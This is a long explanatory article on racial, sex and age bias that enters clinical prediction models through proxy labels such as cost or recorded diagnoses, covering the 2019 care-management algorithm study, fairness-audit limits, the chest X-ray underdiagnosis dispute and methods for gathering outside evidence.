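Among patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. To estimate how far the bias had lowered this share, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in illness between Black and white patients. They compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the white patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. At that point, 46.5% of the selected patients were Black.

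A hospital shouldn't expect a better model to produce this result. The simulation relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can predict perfectly. It also replaced only white patients with Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the threshold never gained a place. The figure also seems sensitive to details of the method. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, describes the same kind of simulation but gives a rise from 17.7% to 36.1%. Either result points to a large bias. Retraining the model gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve in practice.

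### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of test patients each model scored highest. Its last three columns show these patients' share of each outcome in the whole test group.

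| Training label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

A developer who compared only how well the three models find expensive or sick patients would judge them fairly similar, yet the share of Black patients almost doubles between the top row and the bottom one. Predicting conditions instead of total costs selects patients who account for less of all spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%. But they account for nearly the same share of avoidable costs, which a care programme has some chance of reducing.

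The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the label to one that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction. This test used existing records, so it can't show whether any patient's care improved.

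### The manufacturer's reply

The model was part of Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

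This description of the model is correct, and the comparison of costs supports it. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year needs this kind of prediction. But the hospital used the score to decide who should get extra nurses and appointments, so low past spending counted against patients even if they had gone without care they needed.

Care management programmes exist partly to save money, which is a better defence of the cost label. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made the label a reasonable choice, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. However, the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so a hospital that wants savings would do better to predict avoidable costs. The model trained on that label found more avoidable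 costs than the total-cost model did, and 50% more Black patients.

Optum gave a further reply in Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). It called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The study had data on this point. The programme enrolled patients in 1.3% of the patient-years in the sample (one patient-year is one patient's data for one year), and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Simulated alternatives show how much doctors could have changed:

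- If the hospital had picked patients at random within each level of the score, keeping the real enrolment rate at that level, 18.3% would have been Black.
- If it had instead picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each level, 26.9% would have been Black.

Real enrolment was much closer to the random choice, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Enrolment depended on doctors and on administrative rules, such as which clinic a patient attended. The whole process, including the doctors, corrected only a small part of the bias. The hospital didn't prompt doctors to consider patients below the 55th percentile, so a sick patient who scored lower depended on someone noticing them without the model.

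### Chronic conditions are a recorded label too

The study evaluated the cost label mainly by counting patients' chronic conditions. The count relied on recorded diagnoses, so unequal care could have biased it too.

If doctors miss a larger share of Black patients' conditions, the study underestimates the bias. Suppose the records contained 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients' conditions. At the selection threshold, the true averages would then be about 4.2 conditions for white patients and 6.0 for Black patients, instead of the recorded 3.8 and 4.8. Black patients would have 42% more conditions than white patients, instead of 26% more. The spending gap between equally ill patients would also be larger than $1,801. A model retrained on recorded conditions would still rank Black patients too low, though probably by less than the cost model did.

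The records could also overstate how sick Black patients were. Black patients in the sample had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which gave doctors more occasions to record a condition, although they had fewer outpatient visits. Clinicians may over-diagnose Black patients with some conditions, such as schizophrenia. But the records would have to overstate Black patients' conditions by about a quarter relative to white patients' to explain the whole difference.

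The laboratory results and blood pressure readings make this unlikely, because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis and they also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score. They exist only for patients who were measured, so they can't show how large the true gap was. But a cost label that understated Black patients' illness is by far the most plausible explanation for the results as a whole.

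### Where the score is wrong, and for whom

Privacy rules prevented the researchers from publishing patients' records, so they released synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in the real ones. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 48,784 synthetic patient-years to examine the racial gap more closely.

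A score can underestimate how sick a group's members are for two reasons. A larger share of the group may be a type of patient whose illness the score underestimates regardless of race. Or the score may underestimate illness more in the group's members than in similar patients from another group. A hospital could address the first problem by correcting the score for all patients of that type, but this would not close the gap between similar patients in different groups.

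To separate the two, Modenesi and colleagues first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They then grouped similar patients into five "pockets" using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The trees were trained to predict illness from medical history, costs, medications and age, but not race or sex. Two patients counted as similar if many of the trees placed them in the same final branch. The researchers formed the pockets on one part of the data and measured the score's errors on another.

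The average prediction of 1.35 conditions was close to the observed 1.36 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for a group of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who accounted for a third of all patient-years. In the four healthier groups, they were between 0.19 and 0.72 too high.

The hypertension pocket, where the score understated illness in both groups, held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white patient-years. Within that pocket, the prediction also fell short by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients. Modenesi and colleagues detected racial gaps in three of the five pockets.

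Across all patients, the racial gap was 0.65 conditions. A rough calculation shows how much of it comes from concentration. If the four healthier pockets count as one, the average error in the hypertension pocket is about 1.2 conditions worse than elsewhere, and the share of patient-years there is 16 percentage points higher for Black patients:

*0.16 × 1.2 ≈ 0.2 conditions*

Most of the gap therefore lies between patients in the same pocket, but those patients aren't necessarily equally ill, because a pocket with a third of the patient-years is broad. A different grouping by the same researchers isolated the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease. In that group, the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the patients had 7.7. If Black patients are over-represented in that group, some of the gap within the hypertension pocket is also due to their concentration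 among the sickest patients.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simple models that differed only in their label. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions and left an overall gap of 0.13, with no detectable gap in any pocket. This agrees with the 2019 experiments, though we can't confirm from synthetic records what happened to the original patients.

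The cost-trained model also had a large gap between the sexes. Relative to the recorded number of conditions, it overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's. Women's care may cost more at the same level of illness. Alternatively, the records may miss more of women's conditions, as they did in the US kidney data, and part of the apparent overestimate would then be an error in the count. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because it assumes the recorded conditions are correct. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their analysis worked only because a better outcome than cost was available.

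### Industry practice since 2019

Other companies can use the 2019 study's simple test for racial bias on their own products. A model is biased under this test if Black patients are considerably sicker than white patients at a given score. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, used it to check the risk models it sells. The study's researchers also began unpaid work with the algorithm's manufacturer, aiming to include better health measures in a later version.

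Outside checks on health AI now exist, but they are voluntary for companies and hospitals. *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (Duff-Brown, 2026) summarises an interview with Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, and explains why this leads to uneven oversight. It covers certification from NIST (the US standards agency), the Joint Commission (which accredits hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry group).

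Toyin Ajayi, who runs the healthcare company Cityblock Health, estimated in KFF's podcast episode *AI* (2026) that roughly 60% of investment in healthcare AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment, which sets payments according to how ill patients are. Financial outcomes are often the right labels for tools that do these tasks, but a hospital that reuses one of their scores to choose patients for extra care could repeat the 2019 problem. These sources don't establish how many hospitals still select patients by predicted cost. A hospital can check its score by asking the vendor exactly which label it was trained to predict and comparing how ill patients from different groups are at the same score.

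## What a fairness audit on recorded labels can and cannot show

The 2019 study could expose the bias in the cost model because the hospital had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Most auditors have only the label that the developer used for training. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the fairness metrics for clinical prediction. Most of these metrics compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so any error in the records carries over into the audit.

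### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 200 patients in each group have a disease. Doctors diagnose 180 of the ill patients in A and 120 in B, and never diagnose a healthy patient. A model trained on these diagnoses predicts them perfectly, so it flags the 300 diagnosed patients and nobody else. An auditor who compares the flags with the diagnoses finds 100% sensitivity and perfect calibration in both groups. But the model flags 90% of the ill patients in A and only 60% in B.

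Suppose instead that only 180 patients in A and 120 in B were ill, and that doctors diagnosed all of them. The database would contain the same features, groups and diagnoses, and the model would flag the same people. But this time it would find every ill patient in both groups.

An audit is a calculation on the database and the model's scores. These are the same under both explanations, so the audit's result is the same too. No audit of these records can therefore show whether the model misses ill patients more often in B. In statistical terms, the label bias is not identifiable from the records.

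The recorded risk of 12% in group B could come from a true risk of 12% with all cases recorded, 20% with 60% recorded, or 40% with 30% recorded. More data of the same kind would make the 12% estimate more precise but would not show which combination produced it.

An auditor needs outside evidence, such as test results for a sample of patients, or an assumption about how the records arose to choose between the explanations. For example, if the auditor assumes that A and B have the same rate of disease, then doctors must be finding cases in B only two-thirds as often as in A. But disease rates can differ greatly between groups, so this assumption needs its own evidence.

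### What each measure shows

The table compares what an auditor would calculate from the records with the true values under each explanation.

| Measure (A / B) | From the records | True, if doctors missed 100 cases | True, if doctors missed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% / 100% | 90% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Share ill among patients with a predicted risk of zero | 0% / 0% | 2.4% / 9.1% | 0% / 0% |
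| Share of patients flagged | 18% / 12% | 18% / 12% | 18% / 12% |

Measured sensitivity leaves out the 80 undiagnosed patients in B, so the model can miss all of them without lowering the result.

The positive predictive value is correct under both explanations, because doctors in this example never diagnose a healthy patient. But it describes only the patients the model flags, and the patients who are harmed are those it doesn't flag.

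Calibration looks perfect because the model gives 820 patients in A and 880 in B a risk of zero, and none of them has a recorded diagnosis. If doctors missed cases, illness is almost four times as common among the patients scored zero in B as among those in A. The model then meets the sufficiency criterion for recorded diagnoses but not for actual illness.

An auditor can compare selection rates, the shares of patients flagged, without using the label. The model flags 18% of A and 12% of B. This gap is a fault if the groups are equally ill but appropriate if A has more disease. Equalizing the rates would do little good in either case. To match A's rate, a hospital would have to flag 60 more patients in B, chosen at random because all 880 unflagged patients there have the same score. It would find five or six of the 80 missed cases, or none if doctors had missed nobody.

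An audit on biased records can also make a better model look worse. Suppose doctors did miss the 100 cases, and a new model flags all 200 ill patients in each group and no one else. The auditor would count 20 false positives in A and 80 in B, giving a positive predictive value of 90% in A and 60% in B. If a developer raised the threshold for B to close this gap, every flagged patient removed would be ill.

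### Faults that an audit can still find

Recorded diagnoses are still informative about the patients who have them. Suppose another model flags 171 of the 180 diagnosed patients in A (95%) and 84 of the 120 in B (70%). If false diagnoses are rare, most of the 36 diagnosed patients it misses in B are ill, regardless of how many others went undiagnosed. The audit has then found the effect of a real fault. The developer may have had too few patients from B, or a feature may be less accurate for them.

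The gap may even remain when sensitivity is measured against the true outcome. Suppose doctors missed 20 cases in A and 80 in B. In the most favourable case for B, the model flags all 80 of B's undiagnosed patients and none of A's 20. Its true sensitivity would then be 82% in B and 86% in A, so B would still be worse off. If the gap in the records were smaller, the undiagnosed patients could reverse the comparison.

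An audit on recorded labels can also show that a model's predicted risks are too high or too low for one group at a new hospital, or that its performance has dropped after a change in equipment. It is most informative when the records are nearly complete for every group, as in the Swedish kidney register. Labels such as suspected child abuse can include many false positives, so a recorded case that the model misses may not be a real one.

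*Who Gets Missed in the Tail* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, recommends that auditors report how many cases each group has, how many of them the model misses, how uncertain these figures are, what rule turns scores into decisions, and how that rule affects workload. Many developers don't check for fairness at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models Used for Precision Health* (Rountree and Lin, 2025) reviewed 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none of them evaluated a fairness metric.

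### What fairness on a proxy implies about the true outcome

The example with groups A and B shows that a model can be fair according to the recorded labels but unfair in reality. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines more generally when an auditor can draw conclusions about the true outcome from a proxy. It focuses on the sufficiency criterion, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group.

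They used causal graphs with the patient's group *A*, the features *X*, the true outcome *Y* and the proxy *Ỹ*. Many proxies are consequences of the true outcome. Illness leads to a diagnosis, for example, and to spending on care. Simplified, the graphs for these proxies are:

*Unbiased: X → Y → Ỹ*

*Biased: X → Y → Ỹ ↔ A*

The double arrow stands for an unmeasured factor, such as access to care, that differs between the groups and affects the proxy directly. In the unbiased graph, patients with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive proxy in every group: *P(Ỹ | Y, A) = P(Ỹ | Y)*. The US kidney diagnoses fail this condition because, among patients who met the laboratory definition, men were more likely than women to have a diagnosis.

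A proxy can also be a cause of the true outcome, as when a developer predicts high blood pressure instead of a later stroke. This proxy is unbiased if patients with the same blood pressure have the same chance of a stroke regardless of their group.

The table shows what follows in each case. "Fair" means that the model meets the sufficiency criterion.

| Proxy | Always follows | Follows only with further assumptions |
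|---|---|---|
| Unbiased consequence of the true outcome | Unfair on the proxy, so unfair on the true outcome | Fair on the proxy, so fair on the true outcome |
| Biased consequence | Neither conclusion | Fair on the proxy, so **unfair** on the true outcome |
| Unbiased cause of the true outcome | Fair on the proxy, so fair on the true outcome | Unfair on the proxy, so unfair on the true outcome |
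| Biased cause | Neither conclusion | Fair on the proxy, so **unfair** on the true outcome |

The first row follows from the graph. If patients with the same score have the same true risk in both groups, and the proxy depends only on the true outcome, the proxy must also be equally frequent among those patients in both groups. A gap in the proxy therefore proves a gap in true risk. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that true risk is equal, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. Drawing that conclusion requires further assumptions, roughly that the proxy carries enough information about the true outcome and that separate effects don't happen to cancel out. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact form of these assumptions to future work.

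When the recorded label is a biased proxy, passing the audit can be a bad sign. Suppose doctors record 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, and patients with a certain score have a recorded risk of 9% in both groups. Their true risk is then 10% in group A and 15% in group B.

These results depend on the graph being right. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that a patient's features affect a diagnosis only through the disease itself, but this assumption often fails in real records. In the US kidney data, doctors were more likely to miss the disease in patients without diabetes or hypertension, so the guarantees in the table may not hold there.

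#### Adding group membership to the model

A developer who finds a gap between groups on the recorded label may try to close it by giving the model each patient's group as an input. Suppose a patient from group A and one from group B have the same features and the same true risk of 20%. If doctors record 90% of cases in A and 60% in B, the recorded risks are 18% and 12%.

A model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicts 15% for both patients if neither the model's inputs nor anything correlated with them reveals the group. An auditor using the records would find that patients with this score have a recorded outcome rate of 18% in A and 12% in B, and would call the model unfair. Both patients have a true risk of 20%, so the model's estimates are too low, but it is fair on the true outcome.

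Once the developer adds group membership, the model predicts 18% for the patient from A and 12% for the patient from B. Comparing predictions with the records now reveals no gap between the groups. But a score of 12% means a true risk of about 13% in A and 20% in B, so the adjustment has made the model unfair on the true outcome. With an unbiased label, the same step can improve a model, for example when a symptom indicates different risks in women and men. The developer therefore needs to know whether the label is biased before deciding whether to add group membership.

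#### The experiments

Mhasawade and colleagues tested their analysis on simulated data from four causal graphs, with 10,000 patients for each. In one graph, three effects of the true outcome could serve as proxies for it, and one of them was biased. A model trained on the biased proxy was fair on that proxy but unfair on the true outcome and on both unbiased proxies. The unfairness appeared smaller on the noisier of the two unbiased proxies, so an auditor with only that proxy could more easily have missed it. A model trained on the true outcome looked unfair on the biased proxy.

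They also trained a model on the synthetic patient records from the 2019 cost study to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of the score, white patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model made spending equal at that point but widened the gap in chronic conditions. An auditor who looked only at spending would have concluded that the change made the model fairer.

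This experiment treats the number of recorded conditions as an unbiased proxy, although unequal care can affect those records too. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one, and they don't explain how an auditor could recognise a biased proxy without an unbiased one.

### Measuring with a biased ruler

Researchers can measure how far a biased label distorts an audit if they have both good and poor labels for the same patients. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used both kinds of label for 1,506 breast cancer patients. The task was segmentation, or marking the outline of a tumour on a scan. Each MRI scan had one outline that radiologists had checked or drawn and another that software had produced. The software's outlines were less accurate for patients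 aged 40 or under than for those aged 55 or over.

The researchers trained a model on the expert outlines, using equal numbers of patients from three age groups. They then scored it by the Dice measure, which is 0 if two outlines don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly.

| Training outlines | Outlines used for the audit | Young patients | Older patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
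| Expert | Software | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Auditing it against the software's outlines made its age gap look 40% larger, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the software's outlines widened the true gap by 66%.

The age gap also appeared when both training and testing used expert outlines, so poor labels weren't its only cause. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases hardly changed the gap. Young patients' tumours were larger and more varied, which may make them harder to outline. The researchers tested whether each gap was statistically significant but not whether the gaps differed from one another, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction.

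An audit that uses biased labels can overstate or understate a model's unfairness. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank some of the outlines in photographs of women's faces and left the men's unchanged. When half of the women's outlines were wrong, the accuracy gap between women and men was 11.4 percentage points on the altered labels and 5.5 points on the correct ones. When three-quarters were wrong, the measured gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap rose to 17.0. A likely reason is that the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small, so it agreed more often with the wrong labels.

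The researchers also tried a common fairness correction that penalises a model for unequal error rates during training. They calculated those rates from the altered labels. When half of the women's outlines were wrong, the true gap was 5.7 points with the correction and 5.5 without it.

#### Searching for suspicious labels

The 2026 study also tested a way to look for label bias without correct labels. The researchers trained a model on part of the data, applied it to the rest, and measured how much of each outline conflicted with the model's confident predictions. In the face photographs, this mismatch rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women as the share of altered outlines increased from zero to half, and stayed near 3% for men. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) takes a related approach to diagnoses, tracing a model's mistakes to the training examples that contributed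 most to them. The paper tests this method on chest X-rays with deliberately altered labels.

These methods are consistent with the argument that records alone can't identify label bias, because they also rely on the assumption that wrong labels stand out from a pattern the model has learned correctly. When Parikh and colleagues altered every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the model had learned the error. Disagreement can also mean that a group's images are harder to read. In photographs of skin lesions, the disagreement rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered any labels. A high rate is a good reason to have experts check a group's labels, but it doesn't prove the labels are wrong.

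### The dispute over chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on three public X-ray datasets, both individually and combined. Automated tools had created the labels from radiologists' reports, and an image counted as "no finding" if it had no positive disease label. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with a recorded disease that the model labeled "no finding".

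In the Boston dataset, the only one with data on race and insurance, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though that dataset included few patients over 80.

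Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. They argued that random noise could not explain this, because noise would increase both. They suggested that the models were amplifying doctors' known tendency to underdiagnose these groups, and acknowledged that the labels they used might contain the same bias.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, replied that the original study could not establish this cause. Groups can differ in age or in how much disease they have, even if the same image means the same thing in each group. In the Stanford dataset, 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. The original study used a single threshold for everyone, which can produce unequal error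 rates when groups differ in age or disease.

In a simplified example, 90% of patients with clear signs on the X-ray are ill, compared with 40% of those with faint signs, and the model flags only patients with clear signs.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs | 600 | 200 |
| Faint signs | 400 | 800 |
| Ill patients | 700 | 500 |
| Share of ill patients missed | 23% | 64% |
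| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 4% |

Every label in this example is correct, yet the younger group has more missed disease and fewer false alarms. The pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found rules out simple noise, but it doesn't show that the labels were biased.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the test data, which came from a random split of the same datasets and so contained the same labelling errors as the training data. A model that had learned to underdiagnose a group might show no gap on such data, while a fair model might show one because it would correctly flag sick patients who had been labelled healthy. Interpreting the gap as learned underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are right. But then the training labels would be right too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them.

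Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*. In *Diagnosis*, a news report on the exchange, Lee (2022) writes that the original researchers accepted several points about disease rates, biased training data and automated labels, but maintained that the datasets contained biases that developers must address before clinical use.

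The critics are right that the study can't show whether the models learned underdiagnosis from radiologists. If a radiologist overlooked a patient's only disease, the image is labelled "no finding" and left out of the underdiagnosis rate. The original finding still matters, because the rate covers patients whose disease a radiologist recorded. Apart from errors by the labelling tools, these patients were ill, and the models missed them more often in some groups. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays to read first, the ill patients it missed would wait longer, whatever caused the errors.

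The remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for different disease rates by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data. For underdiagnosis in the labels, they consider new labels the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one.

Later studies have found similar gaps without settling their cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applied the same measure to newer models that learn from both images and text. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025) found that gaps shrank for every type of model when a language model, rather than the older software, extracted the labels from radiology reports. This suggests that labelling errors explain part of the measured gap, but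 even accurately extracted labels will miss disease that the radiologist overlooked.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) used 500 images that radiologists had labelled directly, and found that sensitivity for an enlarged heart may differ between women and men. Rereading an image can correct mistakes in the original report, but it can't reveal disease that doesn't show on an X-ray.

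## Finding evidence from outside the label

An auditor can't tell from the diagnoses alone whether doctors missed 100 cases in groups A and B or none. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and the table lists seven possible sources, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it costs | How it can share the label's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a random sample, whatever the model predicted | How many cases doctors and the model both missed | Tests for many healthy people, who must agree to them | The test may be less accurate in one group, or fewer of its members may take part |
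| Blinded expert review | Cases that the first clinician overlooked or misread | Specialists' time | Experts see only what earlier clinicians examined and wrote down |
| Links to disease registries or death records | Cases that another clinic found or that ended in death | Permission to link the data, and a delay | Registries and stated causes of death also depend on doctors' diagnoses |
| Later harm among untested patients | Illness that became serious after doctors decided not to test | Months or years of follow-up | Poor treatment also causes harm, and poor access keeps harm off the record |
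| Severity or stage at diagnosis | Whether doctors find the disease later in one group | Little, if the records include it | It leaves out patients whom nobody diagnosed |
| A second proxy | Whether two imperfect measures disagree more in one group | Little, if the data exist | Both measures may depend on the same access to care |
| Patients' own reports | Symptoms that never reached a clinician | A survey | Stigma or language may keep the same patients silent |

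This order is only a guide, because a good second proxy can be more useful than a registry that misses the same patients the hospital misses.

### Testing a random sample

The model flagged the 180 diagnosed patients in A and the 120 in B. Suppose the hospital now tests a random quarter of the patients it didn't flag, which is 205 people in A and 220 in B. If doctors did miss 100 cases, the hospital can expect to find 5 ill patients in A and 20 in B. Each of them stands for four:

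*Sensitivity in A = 180 / (180 + 5 × 4) = 90%*

*Sensitivity in B = 120 / (120 + 20 × 4) = 60%*

If doctors missed nobody, all 425 tests would be negative. The calculation assumes that every flagged patient is ill, which is true in this example. If false diagnoses are possible, the hospital must also test some flagged patients.

A different random quarter would give somewhat different numbers, so the auditor should report confidence intervals. The table uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small counts.

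| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged patients tested | 205 | 220 |
| Ill patients found | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated missed cases (95% interval) | 20 (9 to 46) | 80 (52 to 120) |
| Estimated sensitivity (95% interval) | 90% (80% to 95%) | 60% (50% to 70%) |

The estimated gap is 30 percentage points, with an interval from about 17 to 43. This interval is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for the large share of each group that the hospital tested.

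Detecting smaller gaps takes far more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% sensitivity, the hospital would have to test about 660 unflagged patients in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85%, it would have to test about 2,400 in each group. That is more than either group contains, so the hospital would have to pool data with other hospitals.

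*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no gap or that the smallest group is too small to reveal one. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes testing whether a gap exceeds a limit set in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero. If the hospital sets its limit at 10 points, the whole interval from 17 to 43 lies above it.

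#### Why the number of missed cases matters

Statisticians have long used the same arithmetic for medical tests whose results affect who gets a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describes a hypothetical study in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of these have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. Applying each group's biopsy cancer rate to the whole group gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

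The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. It would have been 77% if biopsies had found two cancers in patients with normal scans, and 87% if they had found one. If they had found none, it would have been 100%, no matter how many cancers remained undetected among the other 360 patients. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

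In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, doctors verified 10%, mostly those with high test results. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A fully verified study of 100 people would have been about as precise. An auditor should therefore plan for a minimum number of missed cases in each group as well as a total number of tests.

The correction, known as the Begg and Greenes method, also assumes that the verified patients are representative of the rest. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the method uses the share of verified patients who are ill to estimate how many of the others are ill. The estimate will be wrong if doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they looked unwell. Choosing patients at random removes this problem, provided that most of those chosen agree to the test.

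#### Using an existing survey

A population survey can provide a random sample that the hospital could not afford. NHANES, a US government health survey, selects households at random and tests participants' blood. In *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023*, Hu, Le and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 27,437 adults. Of these, 3,467 said that a health professional had diagnosed them with diabetes, and another 1,602 had blood results in the diabetic range but reported no diagnosis.

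In the surveys from 2017 to 2023, uninsured people made up 5.5% of adults with diagnosed diabetes and 15% of those with undiagnosed diabetes. Black people made up 14% of the diagnosed group and 16% of the undiagnosed group. A model trained on diabetes diagnoses would therefore be more likely to underestimate risk for uninsured patients than for Black patients as a group. The surveys can't be used to tell which of a particular hospital's patients have undiagnosed diabetes, or whether its doctors miss the same share of cases as in the survey population.

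A sample of volunteers provides weaker evidence than a random sample. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* used data from UK Biobank, whose participants volunteered. It found 1,703 people with undiagnosed diabetes and 13,077 with a known diagnosis, so about 12% of cases were undiagnosed, compared with about a third in the American survey. The two countries and the definitions of diabetes differ, which may explain much of this difference, but people who volunteer for research may also be more likely to see a doctor.

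### Expert review, registries and later harm

Expert reviewers should not know the model's score, the original diagnosis or, where possible, the patient's group. Reading one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes, according to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. At that rate, one clinician would need about 70 hours to review 425 summaries.

A tissue sample is stronger evidence of a skin disease than a second look at a photograph. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) collected images of diverse skin tones with diagnoses that pathologists confirmed. The AUC of leading models was 29% to 40% lower on these images than in the models' original results, and dark skin tones contributed to the drop. But patients usually have a biopsy only after a doctor finds something suspicious, so even these images provide little evidence about cancers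 that doctors never suspected.

Registries can reveal cases that a hospital's own records lack. A patient with unrecorded kidney disease who later starts dialysis elsewhere would appear in a dialysis registry. But in the Swedish kidney data, women are less likely than men to go on to dialysis, so this registry could also miss more women. Death records cover patients whether or not they had good access to care, but the cause of death is often a doctor's judgement.

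An auditor can also follow patients whom doctors chose not to test. Suppose 1% of the untested patients in one group have a heart attack within a month of an emergency visit, compared with 3% in another. This suggests that doctors should have tested more patients in the second group. The comparison would be harder to interpret over several years, because differences in later treatment would also affect who had a heart attack.

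### Stage at diagnosis and second proxies

An auditor can start by comparing the stage of disease at diagnosis across groups. If one group's disease is more advanced when diagnosed, doctors may be missing early cases in that group, though the disease could also progress faster in it. Some models also use stage at diagnosis to correct labels.

UK diabetes research combines this kind of evidence with a second proxy and later harm. Since 2011, British doctors have routinely diagnosed diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. The result is too low in people with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition that shortens the life of red blood cells. In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men in the UK carry a gene variant that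 causes the deficiency, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 white men. Fewer than 1 in 50 of the affected men had been diagnosed with it.

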